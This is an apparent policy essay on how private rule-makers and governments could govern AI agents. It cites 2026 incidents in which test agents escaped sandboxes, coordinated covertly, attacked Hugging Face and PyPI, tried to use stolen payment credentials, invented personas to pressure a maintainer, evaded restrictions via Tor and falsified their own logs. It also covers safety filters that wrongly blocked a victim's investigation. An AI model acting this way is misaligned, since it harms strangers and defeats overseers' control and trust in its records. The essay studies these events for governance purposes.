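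Trout also distinguishes how carefully a company does something from how much of it the company does. A company that bears 15% of the possible harm, as in the example, has too little reason to be careful or to do less of the dangerous activity, which in 2026 was often safety testing.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could attack software. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents ran with weaker safeguards than its public products and were not supposed to reach the internet or each other. They did both through a shared system for installing software, where they left each other messages. They then broke into Hugging Face using previously unknown security flaws and login credentials that its users had accidentally exposed.

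Two researchers from the AI evaluator METR and one from Redwood Research went to OpenAI to study what the agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Many had impossible tasks, and they attacked mainly to find out how the test's scoring worked. They wanted to fool a check that OpenAI's version of the test did not include, so the attack did not improve their scores.

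None of the rules in the table stopped the agents, which bought nothing, used no app store and worked for no customer. There is no public evidence that an insurer had set conditions for the test. OpenAI had suitable safeguards for its customers' agents but did not apply them to its own agents in the test. According to its technical report, the guardrails it uses in production would have detected the incident as unsafe.

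The victim, Hugging Face, did run into private rules when it investigated the attack. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that staff tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could run on its own computers. It complained that the attacker "was bound by no usage policy" while the filters obstructed its own investigation. Such filters probably protect outsiders most of the time, but they can also hurt the people they should protect if they cannot tell an investigator from an attacker.

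### Claude and the real internet

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models entered real organisations' systems, and Anthropic found a fourth in August. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error in an outside partner's test environment had left the connection open.

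In one case, Claude attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another, the model Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library where programmers get Python software. PyPI's automated security removed the package after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already run it.

The PyPI case tested both payment and platform controls. Claude needed an email address to open a PyPI account, and a phone number to get the email address. When it could not find a free number, it tried to buy one with other people's payment credentials and looked for cryptocurrency to pay with, but neither worked. It then found a free email service that PyPI had not blocked. The sign-up rules and lack of money delayed Claude only until it found a free way around them.

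Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models, but by September it had changed its mind. Its researchers replayed parts of the PyPI case with clearer signs that the internet was real, and Mythos 5 mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models. Even 30% is far too high for anyone to rely on an agent to notice when it is about to break a rule.

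Anthropic has since set requirements that outside partners must meet before they test unreleased models without the usual cyber safeguards. These requirements are fully a private rule, because partners need Anthropic's permission to use the models, and they mainly protect third parties. They resemble the card networks' rules for payment processors more than anything insurers or app stores have written for agents. But Anthropic set them after the accidents, and it still has to police its own tests.

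### The UK government's test

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar accident in the same month. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks to measure the models' full capabilities.

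In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project on GitHub, a code-sharing site. It invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

GitHub confirmed that the agents had broken its terms of service, and helped AISI clean up. But terms of service rely largely on the threat of losing an account, which does little to deter an agent that can open another. GitHub's technical restrictions helped more, though by accident. The agent got around some of them using Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The Tor traffic set off an alarm at AISI, which shut down the tests within an hour.

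AISI has seen no clear sign of similar behaviour outside testing. But the public record probably exaggerates the share of accidents that happen in tests, because developers keep detailed transcripts of tests and have started to search them. Anthropic eventually screened about 481 million transcripts. The first two victims it contacted had noticed nothing, and an ordinary business whose agent did something similar might not notice either.

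Public products also carry protections that these tests lacked. Anthropic found that the cyber filters on one of its released models would have blocked all three incidents it studied in depth. The accidents are therefore poor evidence about how agents behave in shops and offices, where most private rules apply. They are better evidence that dangerous agents can reach strangers without being used in a shop or having any customers.

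### Safeguards that serve both purposes

Defenders of private rules can reasonably reply that the safeguards against fraud and against disaster are often the same. Card networks want to know who runs an agent, keep a record of what it did, limit what it can spend and cut it off when something goes wrong. Anyone trying to contain a dangerous agent would want the same powers.

The 2026 incidents partly support this. Hugging Face had logged more than 17,000 of the attacker's actions, so it could reconstruct the attack in hours instead of days. It then cancelled the stolen credentials. Better identification would also have helped. Hugging Face did not know whose agents were responsible when it announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI made the connection only four days later.

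Commercial safeguards can also pay for themselves, which changes the earlier calculation. Suppose the $3 million safeguard also saved the company $2 million a year in fraud and routine errors. The company and its insurer would then save $3.2 million between them, so they would buy it without considering the strangers it protects. Similarly, a card network that requires reliable logs to settle disputes over ordinary purchases may also get better evidence about cyberattacks.

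But each of these safeguards has a weakness that shopping disputes rarely expose:

- **Identity.** A signature identifies an agent that chooses to sign. The agents that attacked Hugging Face used other people's credentials.
- **Logs.** METR found that agents had learned to make their own records show a different command from the one they ran. About 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained such falsifications, all on a small scale. A record that a bank or website keeps is harder for the agent to alter.
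- **Spending limits.** Claude had no money and still got its package onto PyPI.
- **Revocation.** By 8 July, OpenAI had cancelled its agents' credentials and rebuilt the system they had misused. Agents were back on the internet the same day.

A fraudster who loses a card usually moves on to another victim, but these agents had plenty of time and computing power and kept looking for another way in. Rules that assume an attacker will give up when an attack becomes expensive may work less well against an agent that does not pay its own costs.

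Some of the most useful precautions in these cases have little to do with commerce. AISI now plans to justify internet access for each test instead of allowing it by default, and to monitor tests as they run. A card network has no reason to require either precaution, because neither would prevent chargebacks.

### California's suit against OpenAI

Lawsuits could give developers and their insurers a stronger reason to care about strangers. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. He argues that OpenAI misled the public about safety and that its conduct is a public nuisance, a legal term for something that endangers the community at large. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to order changes at the company and make it give up any profits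 from practices he considers dangerous.

The state's complaint is similar to the economists'. In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General's Office objects to making the public "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from OpenAI's experiments. In the worked example, that cost is the $850 million that neither the company nor its insurer would pay.

Much may depend on whether OpenAI should have seen the attack coming. Huo's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the state calls it "entirely foreseeable". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) supports that view, reporting that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments. OpenAI says that one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, but that the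 managers who handled a security problem in early July did not know how serious this was.

OpenAI replies that the state has singled it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It also points to the reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since. The reply has some force, since Anthropic's earliest known incident dates from January and Anthropic did not find it until August. But any developer will find this defence harder to use next time. OpenAI itself called the break-in a "warning shot", and a company that has read about it can hardly claim that it couldn't have imagined a similar accident.

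A win for the state would affect companies differently. OpenAI has enough money that the threat of a large judgment could change its decisions. The small company in the example would decide as before, because the example already assumes that it is liable for everything. However large the judgment, the company and its insurer can pay only $150 million, and only more assets or insurance would raise that figure.

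The suit may also interest insurers less than its size suggests. Liability policies often don't cover court orders to hand over profits. California law also bars insurers from paying for a customer's wilful wrongdoing. In 2022 a state appeals court applied that rule to the food company ConAgra, which had inherited responsibility for a public nuisance caused by lead paint. The insurers did not have to pay, because the paint's maker had promoted it for use in homes while knowing the danger. Bonta accuses OpenAI of "knowingly" developing dangerous models without the necessary safeguards. If he proves similar conduct, OpenAI might have to pay the full amount itself.

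Claims of ordinary carelessness are more likely to reach an insurer. PPC Land (2026) reports that Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June over the safety of ChatGPT. Florida is seeking damages, and its claims include negligence and strict liability, which requires no proof of carelessness. At least eight states had sued OpenAI over harm from its chatbot by the time California filed its case. Those suits mostly concern ChatGPT's own users, including children, so they would lead insurers to ask about conversations before agents that attack strangers.

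## Who holds private rule-makers to account, and can governments use them?

California can take OpenAI to court because OpenAI's agents attacked a stranger. A business that loses its card payments, its insurance or its place in an app store has fewer options, because it usually agreed to the rules by contract and the company that wrote them also decides whether anyone has broken them. People were complaining about this kind of power long before AI agents existed, and some of their complaints have good answers.

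### No mandate and little right of appeal

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) calls industry's lack of a public mandate a "democratic deficit". Gillian Hadfield is a professor at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark works at Anthropic. They argue that many rules for AI settle questions of value rather than engineering, such as how much health risk to accept for faster innovation. Visa's rule that cardholders are responsible for their agents' mistakes is a small example, because expertise in payments can't settle whether the buyer or the agent's maker should bear the loss.

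Companies usually hear appeals against their own decisions. Apple restored fewer than 2% of the removed apps whose developers appealed in 2025. Genesco had to sue Visa to contest a penalty that Visa had calculated itself. A US agency, by contrast, normally has to publish a draft rule, consider public comments and defend the final version in court if somebody challenges it.

Mueller and Yoo reply that people should compare private rules with the regulators they could actually have. They cite the economist Harold Demsetz's "nirvana fallacy", the mistake of rejecting an arrangement because it falls short of an unattainable ideal. They add that the procedures that make governments accountable also slow them down. These are good reasons to keep private rules, but they don't justify denying people an appeal. The EU's Digital Services Act already lets a developer take a dispute over a removed app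 to an independent body certified by a national regulator. That body's decision does not bind Apple, but Apple can still update its rules as quickly as before.

### Rules that protect the rule-maker's business

In 1980 the National Fire Protection Association considered a proposal to allow plastic pipe around wiring in its electrical code. Makers of steel pipe recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal at its annual meeting, where it failed by 394 votes to 390. A maker of plastic pipe sued, and in 1988 the Supreme Court held that competition law could apply to the steel companies' actions, even though many governments later turned the code into law. Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether such a vote is motivated by safety or commercial interest, because a fire safety body can reasonably worry about burning plastic.

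Companies that control access for AI agents face similar temptations. Chan's post for the research organisation GovAI, *What Role Should Governments Play in Providing AI Agent Infrastructure?*, suggests that a website could give preferred agents faster service or secretly exempt them from its bot filter. Chan had seen no evidence of this at the time of writing but recommends that governments watch for it. Amazon's attempt to keep out Perplexity's agent raises the same worry, because Amazon has its own shopping assistant.

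A rule made for selfish reasons can still be a good one. Card networks wanted to reduce their member banks' fraud losses, and customers also benefited from the better security. A more useful test than motive is whether the rule-maker's own products have to meet the same requirement, because a regulator can check that without proving what anyone intended.

### The antitrust suit over an AI slowdown

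Competition law also limits private rule-making, because it generally forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they sell. Such an agreement may be illegal even if its purpose is safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, rejecting the society's defence that competing on price would lead to dangerous buildings.

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. The Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026) reports their claim that the companies' leaders formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting an AI slowdown. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while OpenAI's Sam Altman had said safety work did not need to wait for one.

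The subscribers have a difficult case if their main evidence is public statements. Competitors can say similar things without having agreed on anything, and US law generally protects companies that jointly ask the government for a new rule. A private promise to hold back models would be riskier, and the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI could come close to that if its members agreed not to release a model that failed a test.

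A waiver would remove this uncertainty, but it could also protect an agreement that has little to do with safety. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about this for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Regulators could explain, for example, that companies may share information about a dangerous flaw but may not agree on release dates or prices. Such guidance would not stop private plaintiffs from suing.

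### How card rules reached lawful games

Card networks have used their control over payments for purposes well beyond preventing fraud. In December 2020 a New York Times column described videos of rape and child abuse on Pornhub. Visa and Mastercard stopped processing payments there within a week, and Pornhub then removed millions of videos from unverified users. From October 2021 Mastercard required adult sites to verify the age and identity of the people shown. These rules protected victims who had no contract with Mastercard, so they do well on the outsider test.

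But the pressure also affected lawful work. In August 2021 the subscription site OnlyFans announced a ban on sexually explicit material and blamed its banks, then reversed the decision within a week, after performers protested. In July 2025, after a campaign against games depicting rape and incest, the game store Steam removed many adult games and barred content that might break payment companies' rules. Itch.io, a smaller store, hid all its adult games from search, including many the campaign had not complained about, while it reviewed them.

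It was hard to tell who had made the decision. Mastercard said it had not evaluated any game or required any restrictions, and that it allowed all lawful purchases. Valve, which owns Steam, replied that payment processors had rejected its policy of selling legal games and had cited a Mastercard rule against sales that might damage Mastercard's brand. A developer who wanted to appeal had no direct contract with Mastercard, and Mastercard said there was no decision to appeal.

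Payment networks can reasonably say that no company should have to support a business it finds repugnant. That argument is strong for a small company with many competitors but weaker for Visa and Mastercard, which few online sellers can do without. AI agents could also be refused service. A bank worried about its reputation might refuse payments for an agent that writes erotic fiction, which is lawful, and call the refusal a safety measure.

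Governments can misuse this power too. In 2015 Thomas Dart, the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, wrote to Visa and Mastercard urging them to stop serving Backpage, a website that carried advertisements for sex work. Both did so almost immediately, though no legislature had voted on his request. A federal appeals court ruled that Dart had probably violated the First Amendment by using threats to shut down speech that he had no power to ban himself.

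### Small firms and easy exits

The cost of proving compliance often depends little on a company's size. If testing and certifying an agent costs $20,000 a year, that is 10% of revenue for a business that takes in $200,000, but 0.002% for one that takes in $1 billion. A rule that barely affects the largest companies could therefore push their smallest competitors out of the market.

Rule-makers usually ask less of small firms. The card networks did this with questionnaires, and compliance was lowest among small merchants. This is riskier for AI agents, because a small company can build an agent on another firm's very capable model. Small firms also have trouble buying insurance. CSIS points out that most specialist AI insurance isn't available to companies that use another firm's model, which include most small businesses in America.

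People who dislike a private rule can sometimes go elsewhere. An agent's owner can pay through x402, and an app developer in the EU can avoid Apple's store. Denton expects these alternatives to offer less escape than they appear to, because even decentralised networks tend to produce a few large exchanges and stablecoin issuers that a government can regulate. He adds that enforcement need not be perfect if it makes unwanted behaviour difficult enough. Being able to leave helps accountability because it lets honest businesses escape a rule-maker that abuses its position, but it also lets dishonest businesses escape.

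### Public goals with private enforcement

Many of these complaints are about who chooses the goal, not who enforces it. Governments could choose the goal and leave some or all of the checking to private companies. The table compares several proposals.

| Design | Who sets the goal | Who checks | Who pays | After a failure | Adopted for AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulatory market | Government | Licensed private regulators | The companies they regulate | The private regulator penalises the company; government can withdraw the licence | No |
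| Voluntary verification in Connecticut | The state names kinds of harm; verifiers propose acceptable levels of risk | Up to five approved verifiers | Probably developers | The state can withdraw a verifier's approval | Yes, as a pilot from October 2027 |
| Compulsory verification under the FRONTIER Act | Congress and the Commerce Department | A licensed verifier | The developer | The verifier recommends corrections and can lose its licence | No; a bill in the US House |
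| Compulsory liability insurance | Government sets minimum cover; insurers set safety conditions | Insurers, or experts they hire | Developers, through premiums | The insurer pays victims up to the policy limit | No |
| Incident database | Government decides what to collect | Government, for compulsory reports | Mainly taxpayers | Companies report what happened so that others can learn | Partly; several states require reports of serious incidents |
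| Catastrophe backstop | Congress | A public official decides whether an event qualifies | Insured companies first, then the industry, then taxpayers | Each layer pays in turn | No |
| Control of payment access | Government | Banks and card networks | Banks and networks, at least at first | The agent loses access to money | No; similar duties exist for money laundering |
| Official identity checks | Government | Websites and businesses, using a government system | Mainly taxpayers | The website turns the agent away | Some countries have digital IDs that agents could use |

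### Regulatory markets

Hadfield and Clark first published their idea in 2019. A government decides what result it wants, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions or a reasonably low number of accidents involving self-driving cars. Private regulators then apply for a licence by showing that their methods achieve this result. Companies have to buy the services of a licensed regulator but can choose which one.

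A private regulator could work in the ordinary way, by writing rules and carrying out inspections, but Hadfield and Clark hope that competition will encourage new methods too. In their example, a regulator of banks builds software that continuously samples a bank's transactions and tests its AI systems. They think the public sector is unlikely to develop such technology. A successful private regulator could also obtain licences in several countries, so companies would not face a completely different system in each.

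Regulatory markets work best where a government can measure the result. For example, it can count fraudulent payments every month and would soon notice a private regulator whose customers do badly. It has no such count for catastrophes that have not happened, so it would have to judge a private regulator's methods directly, which requires the expertise it was trying to buy. Hadfield and Clark accept that regulatory markets won't suit every problem.

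### Connecticut's pilot and the federal bill

An independent verification organisation is a private body, licensed by government, that checks whether AI developers meet safety goals set by the state. The nonprofit Fathom turned this version of the idea into model legislation and funded the CSIS paper that recommends it.

Connecticut is the first state to enact it. Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), which the governor signed in June, the Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five verifiers for a voluntary pilot. The relevant section takes effect on 1 October 2027, and the pilot ends on 31 March 2031. A developer that passes verification can show the result to a court if somebody sues it for injury or property damage that the verification was meant to prevent. It can't use the result against the state's attorney general, or if it acted recklessly,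 misled the verifier or ignored a required correction.

In a statement released by Fathom, Hadfield welcomed the law as an example of a system in which "government sets the safety outcomes". The statute only partly fits that description, because it names broad kinds of harm, including injury, property damage and loss of privacy, but each verifier proposes its own measurements, targets and definition of acceptable risk. The department can reject an application, which gives the public some control. But the department has to run the pilot "within available appropriations", and may struggle to challenge five sets of technical proposals without extra money.

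The state must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, 15 months after it can begin. That is long enough to learn whether developers want to take part, but probably not whether verified models cause less harm.

The federal proposal, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would require the very largest developers to hire a licensed verifier, which would report to the government at least every six months. House members proposed it on 23 July with five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill would cover models that a developer uses only internally, which matters because the Hugging Face attack came from an internal test.

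A verifier would have to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its risk of catastrophe, which the bill defines by the same casualty and damage thresholds as California's SB 53. Congress would set only a very loose goal. Hadfield and Clark want elected governments to make choices like weighing medical advances against a small chance of mass death, but the bill would leave much of that judgment to the verifier, a contractor.

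The bill protects small developers by leaving most companies out. A June draft would have applied to developers of cutting-edge models with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The July bill requires a licensed verifier only for companies with more than $5 billion in revenue over three years, an average of about $1.7 billion a year, and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over the same period. Smaller but still substantial developers would need only a yearly audit of whether they follow their own safety frameworks.

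OpenAI endorsed the bill in September, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Other states have done less. Virginia has ordered a study. California's SB 813, which would have protected certified developers from lawsuits, failed. Ohio's House Bill 628 was still in committee in early August. It would have courts presume that a verified developer is not liable for harm of the kind the verifier checked. A victim could overcome that presumption only with clear and convincing evidence of serious wrongdoing, such as deliberately misleading the verifier. CSIS recommends the Ohio bill as a model, but the bill would make it much harder for third parties to get compensation, even though they had no say in whether the developer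 sought verification.

### Can developers choose their own referees?

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, objects in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (2026) that developers would usually choose and pay their verifiers. A strict verifier would risk losing customers to a lenient one, as credit-rating agencies did before the 2008 financial crisis. Weil doubts that the threat of losing a licence would fix this, because a government able to recognise a verifier's bad technical judgments would have less need for verifiers.

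CSIS replies that the rating agencies had no public supervisor, whereas verifiers would need a licence. Ohio's bill would also bar verifiers' staff from owning shares in the companies they check or working for them. CSIS says Connecticut does the same, but Connecticut's law only asks applicants to describe their conflict-of-interest policies and lets the state remove a verifier that is not independent. Even a strict ban on shareholding would not solve the main problem Weil raises, since a verifier with no shares in a developer still wants that developer to hire it again next year.

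The FRONTIER Act offers a better way to hold verifiers to account. The government would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier had checked proved inadequately protected, unless the verifier had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient correction that the developer ignored. This would give verifiers a strong reason to report problems in writing. The government could also order another assessment to test the first one's findings.

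Regulators could go further and stop developers from choosing their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, describes a test of this approach in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally hired their own pollution auditors. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories cut their pollution.

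This is unusually good evidence that how auditors are chosen and paid matters. But the danger of an AI model is harder to assess than smoke from a chimney, which an inspector can measure twice. Two honest experts may disagree about whether a model is dangerous. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), from the civil liberties group CDT, warns that it is still very hard to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know. CDT sees outside assessment as a way to reduce conflicts of interest, but not to solve that technical problem.

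### Compulsory insurance

Weil would replace the verifier with an insurer. The government would require developers to carry a minimum level of liability cover, and insurers would decide what precautions to demand. An insurer that approved a dangerous developer would have to pay for the damage. The government would mainly have to check that insurers could pay their claims, which state regulators already do.

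Weil draws on the history of Underwriters Laboratories, which certifies electrical products. Fire insurers backed it in 1894 because they needed honest tests of a new technology. Manufacturers now pay for the tests, but Weil argues that the system still works because a dangerous toaster usually threatens the people who bought it. Like Trout, he thinks customers put too little pressure on AI developers, because much of the danger falls on people who aren't customers.

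In the earlier example, a $3 million safeguard cuts the yearly chance of a $1 billion accident from 1% to 0.2%. With $50 million of cover, the insurer could offer a discount of only about $400,000. If the law required $500 million of cover, the safeguard would cut the insurer's expected payments from $5 million to $1 million a year, so the insurer could offer a discount of up to $4 million, more than the safeguard costs.

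If the accident happened, the company's $100 million in assets would leave victims $400 million short. The insurer would also have to know that the safeguard works, and cyber insurers often didn't know this about the safeguards they required. Weil replies that insurers don't need an exact probability, only a price at which they are willing to sell coverage. Insurers covered satellites and nuclear reactors before there were long records of accidents. They could charge more for AI systems that are hard to assess, which would reward developers for being open about their systems.

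A yearly policy could keep up with new models if it covered the developer's whole business. The insurer would review the premium after a major change, such as a large new training run or the release of a model for public download. Weil thinks a developer that can't afford the premium for a dangerous project should change its plans.

He concedes that insurance won't deal with the worst catastrophes. An insurer that would go bankrupt in such an event has no more at stake than a paid auditor. He would therefore make insurers disclose their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones. He also wants courts to award punitive damages after near misses, so that a developer pays for a disaster it almost caused. His best reply to critics is that the same precautions, such as better containment, often prevent both large and small accidents.

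Legislatures already require drivers and nuclear operators to carry insurance, but none has adopted Weil's plan for AI. He suggests adding it to the FRONTIER Act, which already has licensed verifiers and federal oversight. Insurers and verifiers could also work together. An insurer could rely on a verifier's report while risking its own money, or it could hire the verifier so that the developer no longer chose its own.

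### A record of accidents and a public backstop

Insurers and regulators need better information about what goes wrong. CSIS proposes an incident database at NIST with two parts. The first would be voluntary and modelled on a US aviation reporting system that NASA has run since 1976. Pilots report near misses to NASA, which removes their names, and in return the pilots receive limited protection from punishment. The second would require reports of severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure. Illinois adopted part of this idea in July 2026, when it required developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

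The database would need to hold some reports back until companies had fixed the problems they describe. CSIS argues that AI reports need less secrecy than reports of software flaws, because learning that an AI system invented a medical code doesn't help an attacker. That is true of many chatbot errors, but reports about agents can help attackers. A detailed account of how hidden text on a web page took over a shopping agent, for example, could help criminals repeat the attack.

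For the largest losses, CSIS wants Congress to prepare a backstop like the one for US nuclear power. Each company would bear losses up to a set amount, and Trout and colleagues suggest about $500 million. The industry would share a second layer of losses in the low tens of billions of dollars, which gives each developer a reason to care about its competitors' safety. The government would pay only above that. Congress would have to define in advance what counts as an AI catastrophe, since an unclear definition could lead to long disputes. Merck and its insurers, for example, fought for years over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to about $1.4 billion in losses from a 2017 cyberattack. They settled the day before a hearing at New Jersey's highest court.

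A backstop that never paid out would cost the public budget nothing, as CSIS says, but it could still reduce safety, because a promise to cover extreme losses can create moral hazard. CSIS recognises this danger in the US terrorism insurance programme, so it wants companies to bear large losses themselves before the backstop pays. It also recommends collecting incident data before Congress decides how large the backstop should be.

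According to CSIS, insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey expect private insurers to develop a market without such help. If they are right, the database would still be useful, but the case for a backstop would be weaker.

### Using payments to control agents

Denton's proposal relies on companies that already enforce public rules. Governments could require banks and card networks to cap what agents spend, restrict what they buy, and flag unusual transactions for a person to review. The authorities could also prepare a way to cut agents off altogether in an emergency. People's own accounts would work as before. Denton values this approach partly because a government can raise the limits if agents turn out to be less dangerous than he fears.

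He gives a harmless example of why limits might be useful. A Washington Post journalist's AI agent spent $31 on a dozen eggs without asking for confirmation. A spending cap or a required approval step could have prevented that. Neither would have stopped the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because those agents didn't buy anything.

Denton leaves open who should be in charge. He suggests a central bank could handle threats to financial stability, a consumer regulator could register agents' wallets, and a new authority might eventually take over. These are his own views, not the Bank of England's, and no government has adopted the plan.

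Such a law would need to avoid encouraging excessive refusals, the problem illustrated by the disputes over adult games. If a bank faces a large fine for allowing a bad payment but nothing for refusing a good one, it will refuse too many. Money-laundering rules have led banks to close the accounts of charities and money-transfer firms that had done nothing wrong. A law on agents' payments could reduce the problem by listing the grounds for refusal, requiring the bank to give a reason and letting the agent's owner appeal to someone outside the bank.

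### What governments have to provide themselves

Chan expects companies to build most of what agents need, because customers want to control their agents and websites want to recognise them. Only confirming official IDs clearly requires a government. If a business wants its agent to prove to a supplier who it represents, somebody has to check that the official ID is real, and only the government that issued it can do so reliably. Governments could do this fairly cheaply where digital IDs already exist.

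Companies have less reason to protect against failures that spread across the economy. Suppose many businesses use the same agent to manage their stock, and an attacker hijacks all of them through one supplier's website. Each business can check its own agent but can't see the pattern across all of them. Chan suggests combining anonymous data from many companies and creating "circuit breakers" that pause agents in an emergency, as stock exchanges pause trading. US regulators standardised trading pauses only after the 1987 crash. Still, Chan recommends only monitoring for now, with more intervention if evidence shows that private systems are failing. Waiting for that evidence is easier to defend when the problem is incompatible software than when a failure could hit thousands of companies in an afternoon.

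*Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) also proposes a government register of the most advanced models. Developers would confidentially disclose how they trained and tested each model, but would not have to meet a particular safety standard. Business customers would have to check that a model was registered before using it, much as employers check whether someone may legally work. If the government suspended a model's registration, they would have to stop using it.

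The register would make customers enforce a public decision, but neither they nor the developer would choose its goal. It would also apply to foreign developers that want to sell to American businesses. It would be harder to apply to a company that downloads an open model and runs it on its own computers, because no seller is involved in each use. Hadfield leaves open whether the duty to check should apply in that case.
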